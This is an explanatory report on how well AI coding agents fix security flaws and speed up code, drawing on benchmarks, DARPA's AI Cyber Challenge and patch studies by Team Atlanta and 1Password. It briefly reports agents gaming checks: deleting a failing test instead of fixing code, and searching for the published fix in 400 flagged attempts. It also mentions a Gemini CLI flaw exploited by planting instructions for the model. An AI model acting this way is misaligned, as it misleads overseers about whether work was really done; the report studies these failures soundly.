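# Coding agents for security fixes and performance optimisation: what they can do, how to test it, and when to trust it

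## What security fixes and speed-ups ask of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits it, runs commands and uses the results to decide its next step. Developers first used such agents to fix functional bugs, where a program returns the wrong output. They now also ask agents to close security holes and make slow code faster. Security and speed, like memory use and maintainability, are non-functional properties, meaning qualities of software other than which outputs it gives. The agent edits code in much the same way for all these requests, but checking whether the edit worked requires different methods.

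### How an agent repairs a functional bug

The agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's Codex. A program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Claude might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again.

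A small bug in Django, a Python web framework, shows what the loop has to go on. Django's username check accepted a name with a line break at the end, because `$` in a Python regular expression also matches just before a final newline. The developers changed the end of the pattern:

```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A test can submit "alice" followed by a newline and check that the input is rejected. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so an agent can use it to identify the bug and decide when to stop.

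The Django bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for this kind of repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task is scored with tests that fail on the unmodified code and pass after a correct fix, plus regression tests that pass both before and after and check that unrelated behaviour still works. These tests are held out, meaning the agent cannot see or use them while writing its patch (the edits meant to fix the problem). *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) points out that in ordinary work there is often no failing test when a user reports a bug, so the agent has to write one.

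An oracle is whatever decides whether a patched program behaves as it should, such as a test, a crash detector or a reference version of the program. A patch is plausible if it passes the checks it was given, and correct if it removes the flaw at its root cause (where and why the fault arises) and preserves intended behaviour. A plausible patch can still be incorrect because, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a finite test suite samples only part of the domain in which a program operates. Evaluators often compare an agent's patch with a reference patch, which is a human-written or curated fix, but a correct patch need not look like the reference. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' own.

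Even functional oracles can be wrong. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Memorisation can also distort scores. Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix for a Django task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

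### Given inputs, all inputs and measured quantities

In standard 25010, ISO/IEC (2023) lists security and performance efficiency separately from functional suitability among its nine characteristics of software product quality. Performance efficiency means that a product performs its functions within specified time and throughput limits and uses resources efficiently "under specified conditions". Security, in the standard's definition, reproduced by arc42, a reference site on software quality, means that people and programs get only the data access their authorisation allows, and that the product withstands attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, measures correctness by tests, efficiency by running time and memory relative to a reference solution, and security by known types of weakness. It treats correctness as a control because a technique that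 makes code faster by breaking it is not an improvement.

The claims behind the measurements have different forms. Write P′ for the patched program and T for running time:

```text
functional test   P′(x) = y  for each of the given pairs (x, y)
security claim    P′(x) breaks no security rule, for every x an attacker can send
speed claim       T_old(w, m) / T_new(w, m) > 1  for workload w on machine m
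```

The first two lines differ partly in degree, since a functional requirement also covers more than its tests check. But attackers, unlike ordinary users, search for inputs that the tests missed, and they need only one.

A C function, close to an example that Meta uses, makes this concrete:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, name);              /* no length check */
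    printf("Hello, %s\n", buffer);
}
```

The buffer has room for seven characters and the zero byte that ends a C string. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. An input or script that demonstrates a vulnerability is a proof of concept. A small overflow may do no visible damage, so testers build a special version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors and similar faults as they happen:

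```sh
clang -g -fsanitize=address greet.c -o greet
./greet AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA     # proof of concept: the sanitizer reports an overflow
./greet Ada                  # benign input: must still work after the fix
```

Suppose an agent adds the line `if (strlen(name) > 8) return;`. The proof of concept now does nothing and Ada still gets a greeting, so the patch is plausible. But it is wrong, because a name of eight letters passes the check and needs nine bytes, which overflows the buffer by one. Fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail) would probably hit that length quickly. A better patch copies at most seven characters and then adds the zero byte. This prevents the overflow for every input, but the program now greets Alexandra as "Alexand", and a crash detector can't show whether the developers would accept that.

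Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of automated vulnerability repair, set three conditions for an effective security fix: it removes the vulnerability, introduces no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserves the original functionality. They cite an earlier study in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with about 7% failing to fully fix their target and 5% introducing a new vulnerability. Vulnerability repair tools often have only a single proof of concept to work from, whereas tools for functional bugs typically start with a test suite. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in another review titled *SoK*, add that the proof of concept often comes from fuzzing and is difficult to translate into test cases.

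Speed raises a different difficulty. The task a program runs while someone measures it is the workload, and the speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one on the same workload. A program that took 2 seconds and now takes 0.5 has a speed-up of 4. Here are two Python functions that find the entries of one list that also appear in another:

```python
def common(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]      # searches b again for every x

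def common_fast(a, b):
    seen = set(b)                        # builds a lookup table once
    return [x for x in a if x in seen]
```

`common_fast` is much faster than the old function on two long lists of numbers with few shared entries. It is slower when `a` holds one entry and that entry comes first in `b`, because the old function stops after one comparison while the new one first copies all of `b` into a set. It also raises an error on entries that Python cannot put in a set, such as lists, which the old function could handle. A benchmark that timed only long lists of numbers would not show either problem.

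Timings are also noisy. The same code on the same machine rarely takes the same time twice, because other processes, memory caches and processor temperature all interfere. If repeated runs vary by 5%, a single pair of runs with a ratio of 1.03 is no evidence of a speed-up. Some evaluators therefore count processor instructions as well as, or instead of, seconds. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions COFFE, a benchmark that counts instructions on deliberately heavy inputs. Instruction counts are steadier, but they leave out the time a processor spends waiting for memory.

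### From crashes to authorisation rules and timing leaks

Security flaws vary considerably in how much fixing them resembles fixing an ordinary functional bug. The closest match is a memory error with a known triggering input. That input, the proof of concept, serves as a failing test because the program crashes on it before the fix and should not crash after it. The agent can therefore use its usual loop of editing the code and rerunning the test.

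Finding the right place to edit can still be hard. Li and colleagues note that the point where a program crashes often differs from the point where a developer should fix it. Meta found that earlier code had frequently corrupted the program's state, so the faulty function did not appear in the stack trace, the list of calls in progress at the crash. To choose the file to fix, Nowakowski and Keller at Google first tried a simple rule, then asked the language model, and finally trained a small separate model on thousands of past bugs (*AI-powered patching*, 2024).

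Data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination, are somewhat harder to check. A sanitizer can report them, but the fault may appear only on some runs, so one clean run after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked. With SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query, the program may not crash. A tester can write a proof-of-concept attack, but must also write a check that detects whether it stole a record.

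Authorisation flaws are further away still. Consider a function that returns an invoice:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return db.find(invoice_id)     # never checks who owns the invoice
```

Every call returns the right invoice for the number supplied, so the sanitizer reports no errors and a fuzzer finds only valid answers. The oracle needs a rule about who may read what to detect the flaw, and that rule may exist only in the developers' heads. Hu and colleagues describe a tool, FixMeUp, that traces data and control flow to find missing access checks and extracts templates for them. Such a template can help only if someone has already written the rule correctly somewhere.

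Timing leaks are probably the hardest of these cases to check. A program that compares a secret token with a guess, character by character, and stops at the first mismatch takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can recover the token piece by piece, even though the program always gives the correct answer. A patch has to close the leak for every input, and the timing measurements used to check it are noisy. Stopping early is also a standard way to make a comparison faster, so an agent asked to speed up the code could put the leak back.

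### The first repair agents and the first security tests

The first benchmarks for AI-written code used single functions and their tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real issues in whole repositories, and repair agents became known for their results on it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Newer tests are harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports scores of 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, with partial credit, on 100 expert-written tasks chosen for their difficulty.

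Early security results were far lower. In January 2024 Nowakowski and Keller reported that a pipeline built on Google's Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs that sanitizers found during unit tests, up from about 5% with the first models they tried. Meta later described the 15% as a fix rate for fuzzing crashes, perhaps because Google's *Scaling security with AI* (2024) refers to vulnerabilities "such as those caught by fuzzing". In a first round of human review, Google engineers rejected 10–20% of the generated changes that had passed automated checks, because they fixed nothing or made the code worse. Some suggestions deleted the failing test instead of fixing the code.

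In 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzing had found in real C and C++ projects, each with a verified fix. Meta tried several models on a simpler subset of 113, where the root cause lay within one function. A basic patch generator gave the model the stack trace and the functions in it, and the model rewrote one function. The generator then compiled the result and ran the crashing input, retrying if the build failed or the crash remained. This produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the vulnerabilities. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state on many inputs with that of the version containing the verified fix (differential testing). Only 5–11% of the vulnerabilities had a patch that also passed these checks.

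Even that figure is probably a little too high. Security experts examined 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing, all from one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Differential testing had passed 12 of them. The experts accepted 5 of those 12 and none of the patches that differential testing had rejected.

These rates are weak evidence about current agents, because Meta's generator could not browse the code and its models date from early 2025 or before. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes a newer setup in which OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, passes crash details directly to CodeMender, an agent that explores several paths through the code. The gap between 60% and 5–11% still shows how much a check can miss when it looks only for the original crash.

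Researchers have since built benchmarks for security fixes, such as PatchBench, and for speed, such as GSO and SWE-fficiency. There is also some evidence that agents struggle to improve code without changing its behaviour. Xue and colleagues asked agents to improve aspects of Python projects such as documentation, error handling and coding style. No agent had more than 70.0% of its valid outputs pass all the checks that the original code had passed.

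Some people who build and use these tools think agents can already do this work and that projects should let them. Others think an expert must still review each change, because a flawed security fix can pass every test. A third group thinks trust should rest on independent checks that the agent could not see or influence while writing the patch.

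## The view that agents can already do this work

Automated patching is already fast, scalable and cost-effective, according to Andrew Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Carney ran the competition for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and presented its results in August 2025. People who share this view argue that an agent can check its own work on security and speed, because software can detect a crash and measure a running time. They point to how quickly results have improved. They also argue that AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them, so waiting for an expert to handle every fix leaves users exposed.

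### Signals an agent can read

A sanitizer's crash report gives the type of memory error and the line of code that was running. An agent can keep editing the code and rerunning the proof of concept until the crash stops, with a new report after each failure, and nobody has to judge the attempts in between. All seven finalists in DARPA's competition built their patching systems around this loop. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, describe steps that amount to this:

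```text
repeat   find the root cause (some systems skip this)
         write a patch
         build the program, rerun the proof of concept, run the project's tests
until    the patch passes
then     discard duplicate patches and submit
```

An edit's effect on speed can be measured. Meta (2026) reports that its monitoring tool, FBDetect, detects slowdowns as small as 0.005% in live services. An agent with access to such measurements can compare the code's speed before and after each edit and keep only the edits that make it faster.

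The loop works less well when the feedback is poor. Every finalist in DARPA's competition failed on the same four infinite loops in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the systems relied on crash reports, since a program that hangs gives few clues about where the fault is.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven reached the final. Each team built a system that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. The programs included curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities, modelling them on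 old ones, so that a language model could not have memorised the fixes. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required searching a whole repository and 32 required examining a recent change.

The scoring favoured patches, which earned 3 to 6 points, over proofs of concept, which earned 1 to 2. Last-minute submissions earned the lower figure. A team could also earn up to 7 points for correctly linking its findings about the same vulnerability, or lose up to 7 for linking findings wrongly. To score, a patch had to remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. The organisers tested each team's patch against the proofs of concept from all the teams, including ones that team's own system had never seen. The penalty for wrong submissions was fairly small. A team that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost about 6% of its points there.

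Carney's figures show a large improvement on the semifinal a year earlier:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

These counts pool all teams, so a vulnerability counts as patched if any system patched it. Some of the rise also came from changes in the rules. In the semifinal, for example, a system needed its own proof of concept before its patch could score, which held back systems better at fixing than at finding. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted vulnerabilities in the final instead of 70, probably because they leave out five challenges the organisers did not score.

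Engineering failures hid some of what the systems could do. The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third even though their systems stopped making much progress partway through, probably because building Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent throughout would have finished in the top three.

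Carney puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. A proof of concept, a patch and a correct link between them each count as a separate success, so this isn't the price of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Their systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Carney reported 18, with 11 patched, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

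### Patches that passed every check and were wrong

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the winning Team Atlanta, also gave the 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler agents. One was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches code and writes patches, and the other was Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both agents got the proof of concept and the crash report for each vulnerability. The researchers automatically built each patched program, reran the proof of concept and ran functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

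Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 of the 63 vulnerabilities, but the experts judged 20 of those 53 (38%) wrong. They also judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches (46%) wrong. Claude Code's model use cost about $120 for the whole experiment, while checking its patches by hand took a person-week.

One of the wrong patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. An attacker can aim the link outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive, and so reach files that the archive should not touch. The fix should check where the link points and leave the link alone. The agent's patch rewrote relative links as absolute ones, as in this made-up case:

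```text
link in the archive      latest -> releases/v2
after a correct fix      latest -> releases/v2
after the wrong patch    latest -> /tmp/unpack/releases/v2
```

The rewritten link works at first, but it breaks as soon as the user moves the folder. None of the tests covered this.

Two leading finalists did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents of different designs, tried each patch on additional proofs of concept before submitting it, and used a language model to check whether the patch addressed the root cause. Trail of Bits used one agent each for finding the root cause, choosing a strategy, writing the patch and learning from failed attempts, and tested against several proofs of concept throughout. A third team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted no wrong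 patches, though it also filtered its patches strictly and may have patched easier vulnerabilities.

It is hard to say which of these measures mattered, because Zhang and colleagues did not remove them one at a time to see what changed. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed its patches, yet only 23% of its patch submissions were correct, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The comparison with the simpler agents is also loose, because those agents received a proof of concept for every vulnerability, while the finalists mostly patched vulnerabilities they had found themselves. Still, the lower error rates suggest that better checks inside the loop can catch some bad patches that a single crash test misses.

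### The same vulnerabilities in 2026

Another answer to the objection is that the models have improved. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten agent configurations on the same 63 crashes. The configurations combined four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all current in February 2026. Each agent received the repository, the input that caused the crash and the crash log, but no special instructions.

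An agent had up to three attempts at each crash. After each attempt, a program applied the patch, compiled the code, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again. The team then checked all 630 results by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

Team Atlanta gives the number of correct patches and their share of the patches that passed. Dividing one by the other gives a rough pass rate before manual review:

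| Configuration | Passed automatic checks | Correct after manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 |
| Weakest in 2026 | about 60 of 63 | about 36 of 63 |
| Best in 2026 | about 56 of 63 | about 45 of 63 |

The best configuration in 2026 produced about 12 more correct patches than the 2025 agent, which is real progress, but its automatic pass rate was only slightly higher. The weakest configuration even had a higher automatic pass rate than the best one. The progress may be larger than the table suggests, because the 2025 figure pools three runs per vulnerability and the 2026 figures come from one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then.

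Even so, about a fifth of the best configuration's passing patches were wrong. Across all ten configurations, the reviewers found 145 wrong patches and assigned some to more than one type. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was a patch that stopped the crash but changed the program's normal behaviour. For instance, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value, but their code then returned from the function early and skipped work it still had to do. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom, such as by enlarging a buffer when the real fault was an off-by-one error in a length calculation. In 28 cases the agent found the right flaw but wrote too weak a check.

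Other mistakes came from not knowing what an attacker controls. In a Wireshark challenge, many agents set the size of a memory operation using a function that returns the length stated in the packet, which the sender can set to anything. In a variant of a famous flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents allowed remote lookups over approved protocols, when the correct fix was to disable the lookups altogether. Team Atlanta counted 15 cases of each mistake. The reviewers disagreed about 4 patches.

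The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program around it. Team Atlanta also gave one agent several passing patches for the same vulnerability and asked it to choose the best. The agent had no extra tests and no information about which patches were correct. On vulnerabilities where at least one candidate was wrong, this selection did at least as well as the best single agent for almost every number of candidates. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. The team says selection works because a patch that hides a symptom looks worse next to one that fixes the cause. Selection only helps if at least one agent has written a correct patch.

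### More vulnerabilities than people can fix

The argument from urgency is that an imperfect fix now may be better than a perfect one much later. Google's Chrome browser team, for example, had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). One flaw that Google's AI found had been in the browser for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

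Chrome now uses agents for much of the repair work as well. One agent writes several candidate fixes. A critic agent picks the most suitable one, and the two agents go back and forth as in a normal code review. Other agents write tests and run them on the systems Chrome supports. A developer then reviews the result. Google says that language models produce candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, and that versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs that year by late July.

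These numbers are good evidence that agents can speed up a well-staffed security team, but weaker evidence that the agents' patches are correct, because Google did not publish how many candidate patches its developers rejected or rewrote.

Most open-source projects have far fewer people. In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, in which security engineers work with maintainers to find and fix flaws in open-source software using OpenAI's models. It is part of OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme, which the company's *Daybreak* describes as a continuous loop of finding flaws, fixing them and proving that the fixes worked. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits to use it.

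Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Many of the merged changes were not security fixes, though. Some added tests, automatic scanning or features the maintainers had long wanted. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, wrote all eight of its fixes themselves within hours of getting the reports.

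By early November the work had grown to 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues, according to the running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Of these issues, 679 had patches. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, about 70%, and 207 were still open. The tally has no category for rejected patches, so 70% isn't necessarily the acceptance rate. One maintainer wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", but this is from comments that Trail of Bits chose to publish about its own work.

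The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, were still waiting for a patch. This supports the claim that bugs are being found faster than they are fixed. It also counts somewhat against the claim that agents can already do the repairs, since the backlog built up in a project with OpenAI's strongest security models and a team of specialists. Trail of Bits thinks that finding bugs is now easier than the work that follows, which is confirming that a flaw is real, judging how serious it is and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers checked every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produce many false positives.

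In October 2026, events around PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, showed how risky it is to delay fixing bugs. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the vulnerabilities four days before the patches came out, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026). People still ran the repair, and OpenAI, which coordinated the response over two months, credits PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes.

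### Speed-ups in production

For performance, the best published case is ECO, a Google system (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025). ECO made over 6,400 changes to Google's production code, altering more than 25,000 lines. The changes saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores, after adjusting for differences between machines. Google had to revert fewer than 0.5% of them.

ECO searches the history of Google's code for changes that made programs faster and uses them to build a collection of common inefficiencies, such as copying an object when a reference would do. It then uses measurements from Google's running services to find functions that consume a lot of processor time, and searches those functions for code that resembles the old, slow versions. Asking a model to improve every function instead would be expensive and would give engineers too many poor suggestions.

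A language model then writes the change. Here is a simplified example in C++, based on one of ECO's edits, which counts how often each name occurs and notes whether a name is new:

```cpp
// before: two lookups
bool is_new = false;
if (counts.find(name) == counts.end()) {
    counts[name] = 1;
    is_new = true;
} else {
    ++counts[name];
}

// after: one lookup
int64_t n = ++counts[name];
bool is_new = (n == 1);
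```

The shorter version works because C++ gives a missing integer entry the value 0, which the code then raises to 1. The shorter version would be wrong if another part of the program could store a 0 under an existing name. An ordinary compiler can't make a change that depends on this never happening, because its changes have to be correct in every case. A language model can often infer from the surrounding code what the programmer intended.

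Google runs every test that the change could affect, and the model reviews its own work against a list of common errors. The owners of the code then decide whether to accept the change. After release, Google monitors for slowdowns, which can trigger a reversal.

The model's individual edits generally improved speed less than a human expert's did. On three small test programs, the expert achieved speed-ups of 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82×. With the best prompting method for each program, the model's median speed-ups were 1.01×, 1.06× and 1.22×. A few of its edits made the code roughly 30 times slower. Lin and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.0, which is now a very old model, and they argue that ECO doesn't need to beat experts because it can work through huge amounts of code that no expert would have time to look at.

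This is strong evidence that automated optimisation can save money at scale, but weaker evidence of what a coding agent can do alone. Only one of ECO's four ways of prompting the model lets it run commands and react to the results, and a person approves every change. The low reversal rate also doesn't show that each change helped, since Google would have had little reason to reverse one that made no difference.

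Meta's newer system is closer to a coding agent in the usual sense. When FBDetect finds a slowdown, it tries to identify the pull request that caused it. An agent then looks up the affected functions, applies written advice from Meta's performance engineers and prepares a new pull request for the author of the original change to review. Meta says automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. Its efficiency programme as a whole has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but Meta does not say how much of that came from the agents.

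## The view that experts must still review AI security fixes

At Google and Meta, a person still approves each change an agent writes before it goes live. Some security researchers think security fixes still need this step. They start from the premise that a patch can pass all its tests and leave the vulnerability open. Few people dispute this, and Team Atlanta's manual review of passing patches supports it.

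The second premise is that only someone who knows the code can tell which passing patches are wrong. A reviewer has to know which inputs an attacker controls, which other functions lead to the same flaw and which behaviour users rely on, and often nobody has written this down. Tim Jarrett, a vice president at the software security firm Veracode, says in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* that automation can easily patch SQL injection. Cross-site scripting, where a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, is harder, he says, because attackers can often exploit it in several ways, and closing them all may require a person or more context.

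If both premises are true, an expert has to review every fix. The second is weaker, because another program might also be able to spot a bad patch. 1Password has an AI reviewer that comments on the security of its developers' pull requests. Barker (2026), in *Scaling security reviews at 1Password*, reports that about two-thirds of the security team's reactions to the reviewer's comments were negative. People may react more often to bad comments than to good ones, so this probably isn't a fair measure of the reviewer's accuracy, but the company couldn't have let it replace the team.

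### 1Password's test on six complex vulnerabilities

The most widely reported evidence for expert review also comes from 1Password. In August 2026 its new research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, using the access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for security work.

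The agents had to fix six vulnerabilities, which the table lists with their scores on the standard ten-point severity scale:

| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, with some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
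| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code by planting instructions for the model | 10.0 |

All six were in open-source software, and their maintainers had already published fixes that touched several files, functions or code paths. They became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet said in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that he chose recent ones because he wanted fixes too new for the models to have memorised.

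The agents worked in three modes: a single attempt, retries with help from a validator, and free exploration. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which imitated different developers and varied in how complete and accurate their information was. Some gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix.

```text
3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts            =   540 patches per model per vulnerability
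540 × 2 models × 6 vulnerabilities           = 6,480 patches
6,480 − 400 attempts flagged for cheating    = 6,080 patches in the results
```

"Cheating" here means looking for the maintainers' published fix. A separate step checked the record of each attempt for cheating. Excluding the attempts where it was found lowers the success rate, since an agent that finds the real fix is more likely to produce a good patch.

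The two models also graded the patches, using the maintainers' fix as the reference. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the results because the models differed in how they graded their own work. Where the models disagreed, the researchers could review the patch themselves.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures:

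| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password reported as failures. Most of these patches left the program about as vulnerable as before, and 4.5% of all patches added a new vulnerability. According to TechRadar, the researchers think merging such patches without review would do more harm than good. The percentages alone don't establish this, because almost half of the patches removed the original vulnerability. The overall effect depends on how much damage the new flaws and changed behaviour would do, and on whether a team would stop working on a flaw it wrongly believed it had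 fixed.

Yamashita (山下, 2026) reports in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, that many of the failed fixes closed the route that the supplied test used but missed a neighbouring route to the same defect. Agents also overlooked related code in other files. Some followed a wrong instruction in the prompt even after their own tools had returned evidence against it.

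### A fragile patch for Spring AI

1Password rated more than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability as "fragile". A fragile patch blocks the attacker's way to a dangerous operation but leaves the operation in the program. Both models often wrote patches like this for Spring AI. The vulnerable code passed text from users to an evaluator for SpEL, a small expression language that can call ordinary Java code. This simplified example shows the problem:

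```java
// vulnerable: text from the user becomes part of an expression
String e = "#meta['" + field + "'] == '" + value + "'";
parser.parseExpression(e).getValue(fullContext);       // can call any Java class

// fragile patch: escape the quotation marks in one input
field = field.replace("'", "''");

// better patch: use a context that gives no access to Java classes
parser.parseExpression(e).getValue(restrictedContext);
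```

A quotation mark in `field` ends the quoted text early, and the evaluator treats whatever follows as part of the expression, which lets an attacker run Java code. The fragile patch doubles each quotation mark in `field`. SpEL treats a doubled mark as an ordinary character, so a proof of concept that uses `field` stops working. The patch still fails in this example because the attacker can put the same text in `value`.

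If the programmer had instead escaped both inputs, the patch would have worked, but a developer who later added a third input and forgot to escape it would reintroduce the vulnerability. The restricted context prevents an attacker from running Java code through any input. A careful developer would escape the inputs as well, since an attacker could otherwise still change which records the expression matches.

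Excluding the fragile patches lowers the share of clean fixes from 26% to about 17%, one of the headline figures on 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet describes this as 17% of the clean fixes, but the figure is only correct as 17% of all patches. Fragile patches can still be useful, since a project under attack might reasonably block the known route today and replace the evaluator next week.

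### Does reviewing a fix cost as much as writing one?

Mierczuk and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reviewers of AI patches for complex vulnerabilities would spend most of their time rejecting bad code. They add that anyone who understands a program well enough to judge such a patch could often have written a good one. Wheeler quotes the passage in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation.

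A little algebra shows what this claim depends on. Suppose that an engineer who rejects the agent's patch then writes the fix by hand:

```text
u   time to understand the code and the flaw
t   time to write and test a fix after that
v   time to check the agent's patch after that
p   probability that the agent's patch is good

by hand           u + t
with an agent     u + v + (1 − p)t
```

The agent saves time only if *v*, the time to check a patch, is less than *p* × *t*, where *p* is the share of patches that are good and *t* is the time to write a fix. If 26% of patches are good, checking one has to take less than about a quarter of the time needed to write a fix. If 80% are good, as with the passing patches from Team Atlanta's best configuration, checking can take up to four-fifths of that time. Both limits assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

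The engineer needs the time *u* to understand the code whether or not an agent writes the fix. If understanding the code takes two days and writing the fix takes an hour, even a perfect agent saves less than an hour. This is the strongest form of 1Password's claim, and a higher success rate would not weaken it.

However, a model might reduce *u*. SecWest describes a developer who needs days to understand the code for a ten-line fix, and argues that models are most reliable when explaining what a function does and what calls it. But a reviewer who relies on the model's explanation could repeat its mistakes. If the model has missed a second route to the flaw, its summary of the code will probably omit that route too.

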